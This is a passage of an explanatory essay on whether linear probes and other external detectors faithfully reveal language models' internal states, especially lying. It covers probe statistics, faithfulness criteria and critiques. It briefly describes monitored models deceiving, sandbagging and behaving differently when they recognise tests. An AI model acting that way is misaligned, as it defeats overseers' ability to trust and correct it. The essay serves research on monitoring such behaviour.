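# Can probes and other external detectors faithfully explain a language model's internal states?

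## Probes, activations and what "faithful" means

A language model is a program that continues text. It works by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and people cannot tell just by reading those numbers why it produced one sentence rather than another. Researchers who want to know whether a model is lying, or is about to write something harmful, therefore often attach a much smaller program to it. The most common kind is the probe, a classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input and returns a label such as "dishonest" or "toxic". Other detectors use only the text. A newer kind gives the internal numbers to another language model, which describes them in words.

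Researchers disagree about how much to trust these detectors. A probe can label its test examples correctly and still misrepresent what happens inside the model. Critics add that using a second trained module gives researchers another opaque thing to explain.

### From tokens to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Orleans" takes in information from "New", and the vector at "in" can draw on the whole phrase. A small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then processes each position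 separately. After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, so any information that favours "Louisiana" over "banana" must have reached that position by then. The model converts the logits into probabilities, and the program picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

The vectors that the model computes along the way are its activations. A layer does not replace the vector at a position; it adds to it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the rule as a sum:

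r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁾ + Attn⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾

Here r⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector that enters layer l, and the other two terms are the outputs of that layer's attention step and MLP. The running total, called the residual stream, is the usual place to attach a probe. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing of its own. The vector may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

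Two properties of the stream matter for probing. First, rotating the whole space of vectors, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. No single entry therefore has a privileged meaning, so it makes more sense to look for a concept as a direction, a particular mixture of many entries. Second, Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. A fact about the prompt can therefore still be in the activations at layer 27 even if no layer after the fifth reads it.

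### The linear probe

To build a probe, researchers run the model over texts whose labels they know, save the activation vector h at a chosen layer and position, and fit a classifier to the saved vectors. The model itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w·h means w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over all the entries of h. The vector w holds one weight per entry, and b is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b to make the average logistic loss as small as possible. For a positive example the loss is −log p, and for a negative one it is −log(1 − p). A positive example that gets p = 0.99 costs about 0.01, while one that gets p = 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the sum.

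The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two slightly earlier papers, published in 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers, using a version of the formula for many classes, and noted that the fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

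Two of their results still matter for interpreting a probe score. In ResNet-50, a well-known image model, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they listed. The error falls because later layers arrange the information so that a weighted sum can pick it out. They cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier layers, since each layer works only from the output of its predecessors. In a small network for handwritten digits, the layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% before any training, when the weights were still random, so a probe can score well even on a model that has learned nothing.

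A probe's labels deserve as much attention as its formula. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, the lie probe from *Did you lie?* (2026) was trained on a model's own answers about which country a famous city is in. One prompt told the model to be honest, another to lie and then confess, and a third to lie and then double down. The question "did you lie?" followed each answer. Labels made this way record which instruction the model received. Using them as labels for lying assumes that the model knew the right country and followed the instruction, which is a mild assumption for famous cities.

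### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two entries, and that a researcher had saved four of them. All the numbers here are invented.

| Activation h | Label | Score after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | lie | 2.5 |
| (6, 2) | lie | 2.5 |
| (2, 0) | honest | −2.5 |
| (0, 4) | honest | −2.5 |

A straight line separates the two groups perfectly. Once w and b define such a line, doubling them always lowers the loss, so the weights would grow without limit. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on the size of w. With a penalty of 0.075(w₁² + w₂²) added to the average loss, the best fit to one decimal is w = (1.0, 0.5) and b = −4.5.

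A new vector, (5, 3), scores 5 + 1.5 − 4.5 = 2.0, which gives p ≈ 0.88, so the probe labels it a lie. The vector (3, 2) scores −0.5, or p ≈ 0.38, so the probe labels it honest. The vectors (4, 6) and (6, 2) are far apart but get the same score, because the score depends only on how far a vector lies along the direction w. Differences at right angles to w don't affect it. When an activation has thousands of entries instead of two, the score leaves out nearly everything in it.

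### How researchers score a detector

A score becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold and flags everything above it. Take a detector that has scored 10 lies and 100 honest answers, again with invented counts:

| Score | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| above 2 | 6 | 2 |
| between 0 and 2 | 3 | 18 |
| below 0 | 1 | 80 |

With the threshold at 0, the detector flags 9 of the 10 lies (a true positive rate of 0.90) and 20 of the 100 honest answers (a false positive rate of 0.20). Of the 29 answers it flags, 20 are honest. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers the false positive rate to 0.02 and the true positive rate to 0.60. Accuracy is a poor summary here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 100 times in 110. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of lies and the share of honest answers that the detector gets right. It is (0.90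 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85 at the lower threshold, and 0.5 for the detector that never flags anything.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. The table has 1,000 such pairs. The lie scores higher in 901 of them, counting each pair in the same row as half, so the AUROC is about 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that lies tend to score lower than honest answers.

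A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. When the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%.

### Text-only detectors

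Text-only, or black-box, detectors use only what the model writes and perhaps the probabilities of its output tokens. One kind is a second language model that reads the first one's answer and written reasoning and rates whether it lied. Another asks the model a follow-up question and examines the reply. Such methods can still support claims about beliefs if one accepts a behavioural notion of belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts such a notion and infers what a model believes from its inputs and outputs alone. Roughly, a model believes what it consistently says when asked directly. Text-only detectors also provide a baseline for probes. If one does as well as a probe on the same cases, the probe's score is no evidence that access to the activations added anything.

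### Four claims that a good score may seem to support

Suppose a probe for lying reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out data. People draw conclusions of very different strength from a number like that:

1. The probe predicts the label.
2. The concept is decodable from the activations.
3. The model uses the concept to produce its output.
4. The concept, as the probe reads it, is the model's own belief or intention.

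A probe can predict the labels in its test data for reasons that have little to do with the concept. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* gives the hypothetical example of a probe trained to detect mentions of France. If most of the training texts that mention France also mention Paris, the probe may learn to detect Paris instead. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a real case. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, with impressive accuracy, on data that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences of the form "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in sentences without "not".

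Another reason the *AgentDecept* result supports less than its AUROC suggests is that its probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from agents running on Gemini. The probes show that signs of falsification in the text can be detected from GLM's activations, but not what happened inside Gemini, because nobody read Gemini's activations.

Calling a concept decodable means that the activations carry the concept itself, not just something correlated with it. The claim also depends on how powerful a classifier is allowed. A large nonlinear probe may compute the concept from information that the model never combined. This is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes, although a linear probe can just as easily detect a correlate instead of the concept.

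A probe may recover information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov attributes this problem to the separation of the two training steps. Researchers train the model on its task, then train the probe on the model's representations, and the original task plays no part in the second step. Bau Lab gives the example of a probe that recovers the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, though the model probably doesn't use that number. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's (2023) criteria, under which a model represents something only if it uses the information in its activations to perform its task.

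Researchers can check whether a model uses the information in its activations through an intervention, which is a deliberate change to those activations. For example, a model should favour "are" over "is" after the word "People". Herrmann and Levinstein explain that if an experimenter edits the activation from plural to singular and "is" becomes more probable, the model was using grammatical number. Truth is harder to test this way. Accurate beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two give opposite answers, so the experimenter has to know the model's aim to make a clear prediction about the edit's effect.

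The claim about belief is stronger again. A model that writes a detective story has to keep track of what the detective takes to be true, and this shapes every line of dialogue, but it is not what the model takes to be true. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the general point that a mind can have representations that are not beliefs, and that a belief answers to a special standard: it is defective if it is false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, all of them matters of degree:

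- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it treats "A is to the left of B" and "B is to the right of A" alike, gives "not P" the opposite value to P, and extends to combinations such as "P and Q".
- Uniformity: one way of decoding it works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to settle what to output.

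They leave open whether any language model has such a representation. Their requirements cover only belief. Showing that a probe detects an intention, such as a plan to deceive, would take further evidence, since a model could hold every relevant belief without planning anything.

Which of these claims matters depends on the purpose. A filter for toxic messages only needs to predict the label reliably on the messages it receives. An explanation of why the model refused a request has to be about information the model used. Saying that a model lied involves a claim about its beliefs.

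### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its output. A component trained on human-written reasons, for example, may produce highly plausible explanations of another system's decisions that have no connection with how those decisions came about. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

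Two of their rules for testing faithfulness conflict with common practice with probes. The first excludes human judgement of how good an explanation looks, because that measures plausibility. The second excludes labels that humans supply as the right answer, because these bring in ideas about what the model ought to do. Researchers break the second rule when they train and test a probe on statements labelled true or false, because the probe's accuracy measures how well its output matches the facts, and the model may have the facts wrong. The rule is less of a problem for labels that describe the model's own conduct, such as whether it followed an instruction to lie.

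A more formal definition comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, written at Guide Labs. They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation predicts what an intervention will do to the output. If Δ is the change in a logit that one observes after the intervention, and Δ̂ the change that the explanation implied beforehand, then

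|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance fixed in advance. Validity means that the intervention belongs to a family that the model's training has prepared it for. Without this, the output after the edit may only reflect how the model extrapolates to states it has never met.

The toy probe illustrates both conditions. Subtracting (4, 2) from the activation (4, 6) moves it straight back along w to (0, 4), and the score falls from 2.5 to −2.5. Suppose the experimenter predicts that the logit of "yes", in reply to "did you lie?", will fall by 3, with a tolerance of 0.5. A fall of 2.8 would count as agreement, while a fall of 0.1 would mean that the answer hardly depends on what the probe reads, whatever its AUROC. The edit also meets the validity condition, because an honest answer produced the vector (0, 4), so the result is within the observed range. Subtracting (40, 20) would give (−36, −14),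 which is far from anything in the data, so an odd output would reveal little about how the model normally works.

The experimenter had to supply the predicted fall of 3, because the formula w·h + b yields a label and contains nothing about logits. Madsen and colleagues accordingly list probes as violating agreement, since the presence of information does not imply its use. That goes a little too far. Their argument shows that a probe comes with no guarantee of agreement, but a particular probe may still pass once somebody runs the intervention. They grant that methods applied after training can in principle succeed. They also have a product that takes the alternative approach, a language model called Steerling-8B with named concepts in its computation. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned years earlier that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any other.

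An explanation simplifies, so it will depart from what the model did on some inputs and shouldn't be expected to score perfectly on such tests. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and over which inputs. A lie probe might be faithful enough for short factual answers but useless for long negotiations, and knowing where it works would be more informative than a general yes or no.

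### Lies and errors

A model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and makes an error when it asserts something false that it believes to be true. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it is lying if it believes the capital is Canberra, and making an error if it believes the capital is Sydney. A model that believes the capital is Sydney but answers "Canberra" in order to mislead is also lying, even though its answer is true.

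Unlike many definitions of lying, this definition does not require an intent to deceive. A model that gives a wrong answer because the user told it to lie is lying, even though it fools nobody. This means a detector doesn't have to establish intent, and researchers can produce lies on demand for training and testing. The detector must still establish what the model believes, which is the hard part. A fact-checker can show that a statement is false but cannot tell whether it is a lie or an error. A probe trained on true and false statements has the same limitation unless the model believed all the true ones and none of the false ones.

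One way to test whether a model believes its answer is to ask the same question in a neutral setting and treat a consistent answer as its belief, similar to the behavioural approach in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. This works well for a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital unless it has a reason to say otherwise, but it would also count a false answer as sincere if the model gave that answer in every setting.

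## The argument that an added module compounds opacity

Critics of probes worry that adding a detector leaves researchers with two opaque systems instead of one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the same argument about models that courts and hospitals use, such as those that predict whether police will rearrest a released prisoner. Developers often trained an accurate model that nobody could understand, then trained a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin thought they should train a model people could understand in the first place.

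She argues that if an explanation matched the original model on every input, nobody would need the original. So an explanation used alongside the original must get some cases wrong, and someone reading a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of those cases. If a decision turns out badly, the fault may lie in either model, so there are two to troubleshoot.

Two works from 2026 apply the argument to language models. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues object that methods for analysing a finished model rely on approximations separate from the model's own computation. Madsen and colleagues trace the problem to training. They argue that standard training rewards only good predictions, so nothing pushes the model to arrange its activations into units that people can name. They developed Steerling-8B, which has such units built in,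 so they stand to benefit from this conclusion.

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A language model is opaque: nobody can tell from its numbers alone why it produced a given output.
2. A detector is a separate module, which researchers add after the model's training.
3. A module simple enough to follow can't match the model everywhere, so it will sometimes misdescribe it.
4. A module complex enough to match the model more closely is opaque in its turn.
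5. The model's training did nothing to make the module's readings correspond to the model's computation.
6. Anyone who relies on a reading therefore has to trust both the model and the module, and can't tell from the reading alone when the module is wrong.
7. So adding the module increases the user's uncertainty.

People who make this argument often fail to distinguish three claims: that the module is itself opaque, that its errors add to the model's, and that nothing in training ensures that it reflects what the model computes. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

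### Copies and partial descriptions

Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that should replicate most of what the original does. A copy that is simpler than the original must be wrong somewhere, but this doesn't apply to a probe, which describes only part of the model's computation. A lie probe doesn't predict the next token, and a perfect one would be right about every lie while being much smaller than the model it reads. Similarly, the statement "The model is treating this subject as plural" can be entirely true while leaving out almost everything else the model is doing.

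An explanation that leaves things out can be accurate but uninformative, as Rudin illustrates with an image classifier. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that mattered to the classifier's decision. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Both may correctly show which parts of the picture the classifier used, but neither explains why it labeled the picture a husky rather than a flute. Similarly, a probe that reads "harmful request" both when the model refuses and when it complies may be correct each time without explaining why the model's responses differ.

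So whether a given probe misdescribes the model is something to find out by testing it. Its small size doesn't settle the matter.

### Is the module itself opaque?

Whether an added module compounds opacity depends on the module. A linear probe is at the simple end. For activations with 4,096 entries, it has 4,097 fitted numbers, and anyone can recompute its score and list what each entry contributed. When the probe is fitted with a penalty on the size of the weights, the problem has exactly one best solution, so two researchers who use the same data and penalty should get the same probe.

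That isn't true of every added module. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time, in the hope that people can interpret each one. Madsen and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points learn different dictionaries. Because the model was the same, the differences must come from the autoencoders. This is the clearest case of an added module introducing its own uncertainty, which a penalised linear probe avoids.

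However, a reader can follow a linear probe's arithmetic without knowing what its direction represents. Rudin describes a similar gap in a public dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to score the risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to explain COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that its scores may correlate with race only because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data. ProPublica could read every weight in its linear model, but if Rudin is right, it was wrong to assume that two models with similar outputs must use the same information.

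Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes had the same weakness: their weights were open to inspection, but only sentences containing "not" exposed the problem.

A small transformer can also serve as a probe. It takes in the activation vectors from every token position, uses attention to weight them, and returns a single score. This could help detect a lie that unfolds over several sentences, where no single position carries enough evidence. But nobody can tell from the transformer's weights why a particular passage got a high score. To find out, researchers would have to study the probe with the same methods they use on language models, so the objection that it adds a second black box is correct in this case.

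A second language model is at least as hard to follow, and the fluent sentences it produces can be plausible whether or not they are faithful. A sentence such as "the model knew the answer was Canberra and chose to hide it" looks more like an explanation than a probe's output of 0.88 does.

Building concepts into a model doesn't guarantee that their labels fully describe them either. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a built-in variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The variable affects the output exactly as the explanation predicted, but its label is incomplete. *No silver bullet*, a reply to proposals like Rudin's, argues that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model and that the models called interpretable need explaining too. If so, the demand for an explanation that needs no further explanation counts against these models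 as well as external detectors.

### Do the errors add up?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *SEER* that external methods use one black box to explain another and thereby increase "the potential uncertainty". They support the claim with a citation but do not measure the uncertainty.

One of their experiments bears on whether a more complex module works better. Several detectors used activations from four open models, each with between seven and nine billion parameters, to sort question-and-answer pairs into safe and harmful. On the unmodified models, linear probes were right between 78.8% and 91.2% of the time, while a more elaborate detector, which used attention, was right between 59.6% and 69.0% of the time. This was a single task, and the elaborate detector came from work on image generators, so the result doesn't rule out transformer probes in general. It does suggest that researchers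 can get good accuracy without an opaque module. Like any such score, though, these percentages don't show whether the models used the information.

Chen and colleagues proposed retraining the model so that activations for the same concept cluster together and those for different concepts move apart. They still needed a way to read the result, so they compared each activation with the average for each concept. This was right between 82.1% and 83.9% of the time on the four retrained models, and linear probes did at least as well on all of them. A later version, *Beyond External Monitors* (2026), drops from its abstract the claim that an added module increases uncertainty. It presents the method as a way to make models easier to monitor, which seems a better description of what the experiments support.

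Errors compound when a user needs both the model and the added module to be right. Suppose a judge relies on a prediction that is correct nine times in ten and an explanation that matches the model nine times in ten. If the two fail independently, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. A lie detector, by contrast, checks the model's answers without changing them, and its mistakes are missed lies or false alarms. A detector with known error rates can therefore still leave its user better informed.

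Rudin argues that if an explanation model is right 90% of the time, one can't trust its explanations, because a tenth of them are wrong. That is a fair objection for a defendant, because the one explanation that matters to them may be wrong. It is much less convincing for a researcher who uses a probe to decide which of 10,000 transcripts to read first. Both would benefit from knowing where the errors fall. If a probe fails mostly on sentences containing "not", its users can work around that only after someone has found the pattern.

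A second language model used as a check may share the first model's misconceptions if both learned from much the same text. It would then tend to approve the first model's mistakes in exactly the cases where a check would be most useful. Multiplying the two error rates, as if the errors were independent, would make the pair look safer than it is.

### Does anything tie the module to the model?

Madsen and colleagues' claim that a model's representations "have no reason to be interpretable" is too strong. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, using human concepts. A model that tracks whether a subject is plural, or which character is speaking, will predict the next word better. Training therefore favors representing many things that people have names for, though it doesn't favor representing each of them as a single direction. The defensible claim is that training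 doesn't guarantee a representation for any particular label, such as "this answer is a lie."

How closely a module is tied to the model's internal state depends on the module. A linear probe is tied to it because the probe's score can only change if the activations change along the probe's direction, but the probe has no tie to the model's output. A small transformer reads the same activations but, like any powerful probe, may compute the concept itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the model. A second language model has no connection to the activations if it reads only text. If it receives the activations, it may still fill gaps with its own knowledge of what would make a sensible answer.

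Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared models' explanations of their own behaviour with explanations written by other models. They measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related questions. Across 18 models and 7,000 altered questions on health, business and ethics, the models' own explanations improved prediction by 11% to 37% on the study's scale. Other models' explanations helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of self-knowledge that an outside explainer can't replicate.

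The result supports the complaint about outside modules, at least for explainers that work from text. It doesn't show whether the complaint applies to detectors that read activations, which have information these explainers lacked. Between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations were also highly misleading.

Researchers can also link a probe to the model's output afterwards, by editing what the probe reads and observing whether the output changes as predicted. Gao and colleagues accept that interventions partly fix the fault they find in other methods, but object that interventions yield many small, local findings that are hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour. This matters less for a lie probe, because its users want to know about one variable and do not need a theory of the whole model.

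Madsen and colleagues raise another difficulty, which they call explanatory multiplicity. Two training runs can produce models that perform equally well but work differently inside, so that the same method explains the same output in contradictory ways. This hardly counts against the method's faithfulness, because models that work differently should get different explanations. But this does mean that a probe that passed its tests on one version of a model needs testing again on the next.

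### Useful without being exact or transparent

An explanation can be false in some respects and still be good. In *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman quotes an example from her co-blogger Keith O'Rourke. Triangles on a plane work for navigating short distances even though the Earth is round, while triangles on a sphere are used for long ones. On this view, an explanation is an idealised model, like a frictionless plane in physics, and Rudin misunderstands its purpose when she demands that it agree with the original everywhere. A probe that treats lying as one direction may be a good idealisation of something messier.

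The reply works if users know where the idealisation fails, as navigators do. On the Earth's surface, the angles of a triangle with sides of 1,000 km add up to about 180.6 degrees instead of 180, and spherical geometry gives the error for any other size. No comparable theory predicts how wrong a lie probe will be when the conversation moves from capital cities to contract negotiations. O'Rourke used the triangles to defend simple models of the world, but he was suspicious of explanations of black boxes, which he thought could turn into "stories" that merely yield similar predictions.

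Another reply is that reliability can justify trust without transparency. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if its algorithms are opaque. A doctor who turned down a more accurate test because she didn't understand how it worked would be putting her own understanding ahead of her patients. By the same reasoning, a company should use a probe if it catches more toxic messages than the company's readable rules do.

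This seems right for toxic messages, where people can read a sample and count the mistakes. It is much harder to apply to lies. A doctor can learn whether the patient recovered, but nobody later finds out what the model believed. We therefore can't know how often a lie detector has been right, only how often it agreed with labels that somebody had to assign by other means.

Some interpretability researchers defend probes as one of several imperfect tools. They concede that no current method, internal or external, is likely to give near-certainty about a system much more intelligent than its overseers. But they think critics hold probes to a standard that the alternatives also fail. Reading a model's outputs can fail because a deceptive model can write what its readers hope to see, and behavioural tests can fail because the model may recognise that it is being tested. On this view, a probe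 should be judged by whether it makes a set of safeguards work better. Probes might also be useful on earlier, less capable models, which may already be dangerous and should be easier to check.

The strength of this reply depends on whether different tools fail on different cases. Suppose a text-only detector misses 20 of every 100 lies and a probe misses 40. If the misses are independent, only 8 lies go undetected by both. If the probe misses every lie that the text-only detector misses, 20 still go undetected, and the probe has added only false alarms. Because a probe has access to activations, its failures could plausibly differ from those of a text reader, but they may not, since the probe may have learned to respond to the same wording.

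### Moving the cost into validation

In *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, Gerard Boxo objects to the pragmatic case for using a model's internals in safety decisions without understanding the model deeply. Boxo argues that this only postpones the work of understanding the model until people have to validate their tools. Deception probes show why the pragmatic approach is appealing. Researchers train a linear probe on a few examples of deception, and it generalises surprisingly well. There is even evidence that such probes may work on models deliberately trained to underperform.

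Validating a deception probe requires cases where the model was deceiving and cases where it was not. A researcher can't tell a lie from an error by the text alone, so labelling the cases correctly requires knowing what the model believed, which is what the probe was supposed to reveal. The researcher can use cases where the answer seems obvious, such as a model following an instruction to lie about a famous city. But then the validation covers only those cases, and relying on the probe elsewhere means assuming that spontaneous deception looks similar inside the model.

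Boxo regards probes as reasonable for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) and for checking text against a written set of rules, both of which people can judge from the text. He thinks probes for internal deception can't be validated until there are advances in understanding the model's mechanisms or in testing its behaviour.

This is the most serious difficulty for the pragmatic replies. It doesn't depend on the probe being opaque, because a perfectly readable probe would need the same labels. A text-only lie detector would need them too, so Boxo's point gives no reason to prefer text. Researchers can reduce the difficulty by training a known hidden behaviour into a model, so that the labels come from the training procedure. They must then show that the trained behaviour resembles one that arises by itself.

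### What the argument establishes

The argument works against anyone who trusts a detector's reading without separate evidence that it is faithful. A probe can use simple arithmetic and score well on labelled examples without describing the model's computation. Standard training doesn't rule this out, and higher accuracy on the same labels wouldn't either.

The argument doesn't establish that a detector leaves its users more uncertain, because only experiments can support its premises. A simple module may or may not misdescribe the model, depending on the concept and the inputs. Testing whether the model uses the information a probe reads requires interventions, and some studies have found models that don't use information a probe can decode. Researchers also need to measure how often a detector errs and whether its errors coincide with those of other checks. The answers may well differ between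 a linear probe and a second language model, so a single verdict on all external modules is probably too coarse to be useful.

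## The statistics of reading a concept from activations

Much of the uncertainty about a linear probe comes from the data. Researchers must infer from a limited number of labelled activations which direction, if any, corresponds to the concept. The probe's arithmetic isn't a source of uncertainty, because anyone can check it.

### More directions than examples

We can give each of the four invented activations from earlier, two from lies and two from honest answers, a third entry that rises with the length of the answer. In this small sample, the lies happen to be longer. Two different probes now fit the labels perfectly. Probe A ignores length, with w = (1, 0.5, 0) and b = −4.5. Probe B uses only length, with w = (0, 0, 1) and b = −1.

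| Activation | Label | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6, 4) | lie | 2.5 | 3 |
| (6, 2, 2) | lie | 2.5 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 0) | honest | −2.5 | −1 |
| (0, 4, 0) | honest | −2.5 | −1 |
| (5, 3, 0) | new | 2.0 | −1 |
| (3, 2, 4) | new | −0.5 | 3 |

The probes disagree about both new answers, and their accuracy on the training data gives no reason to prefer either.

The extra entry also makes a perfect fit less impressive. Suppose the first and third activations were labelled as lies and the second and fourth as honest. In two dimensions no line separates these groups, because the segment from (4, 6) to (2, 0) crosses the segment from (6, 2) to (0, 4). With the third entry, w = (−1, −1, 2) and b = 3 give the new "lies" a score of 1 and the others −1. A plane can now separate the four activations under any labelling. With d entries, a linear probe can fit any labels on d + 1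 examples, barring exact coincidences in their positions. If activations have 4,096 entries, a probe can perfectly fit 4,097 examples labelled by coin toss.

Testing on held-out data exposes a probe that has memorised random labels. But if lies are longer than true statements in both the training and held-out data, the test can't distinguish a probe that detects lying from one that detects length.

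### Why a probe picks up correlates

A probe can use length even when the concept alone is enough to separate the data. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this often happens with probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Unpenalised logistic probes approach the same solution on separable data if training runs long enough. Even when the concept and the other features occupy separate entries of the representation, and the concept alone gives 100% accuracy, the probe puts some weight on the other features if these separate the examples nearest the boundary.

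The toy data meet these conditions if the first two entries carry the concept and the third carries only length. A probe that uses only the first two entries has (2, 1) as its best direction, with a margin of about 2.24. Adding the third entry changes the best direction to (2, 1, 1) and widens the margin to about 2.45. Both probes classify every training example correctly. But the new activation (3, 2, 4), which comes from an honest answer, scores 12 on the second probe because the answer is long. That is above the probe's threshold of 10, so the probe labels the answer a lie.

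The proof shows that the weight on the correlate isn't zero, but not how much harm it does. Kumar and colleagues therefore also proposed measuring the harm by testing the probe on cases that break the correlation, here short lies and long honest answers. They compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on answers of only one length. If the first probe is right 60% of the time and the second 90%, the "spuriousness score" is |1 − 0.6/0.9| ≈ 0.33, where 0 would mean that the two are equally accurate. Researchers can also add such cases to the training data, but only for correlates they have thought of.

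### Looking for knowledge without labels

Labels that people supply cause a separate problem, because they record what people take to be true. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Researchers turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and save the activations for both. They normalise the two sets separately, to remove the difference that comes merely from ending in "Yes" or "No". A linear probe then assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two texts, and training minimises

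[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over the pairs. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises the evasive solution of giving both texts 0.5. The training uses no labels, and Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to pass the test.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether a question contains the letter q by assigning p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with a q, and the reverse to questions without one. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every pair. They also proved, using a version of the loss that they had corrected for a bias, that for any CCS probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, another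 probe sorts them that way with the same loss.

Such probes exist in theory, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and ran experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS had done well without the extra word, but its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% with it. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, produced a probe that identified the word perfectly.

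In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion on whether the review was positive or negative, and the CCS probe learned to predict her opinion. Two other label-free methods failed in the same ways. Alice's opinions are not the model's own, but they meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of coherence under negation just as well as the model's own beliefs would.

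### Information in the text and in the activations

Even a probe that detects the right concept may reveal little about the model. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treated probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which an activation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

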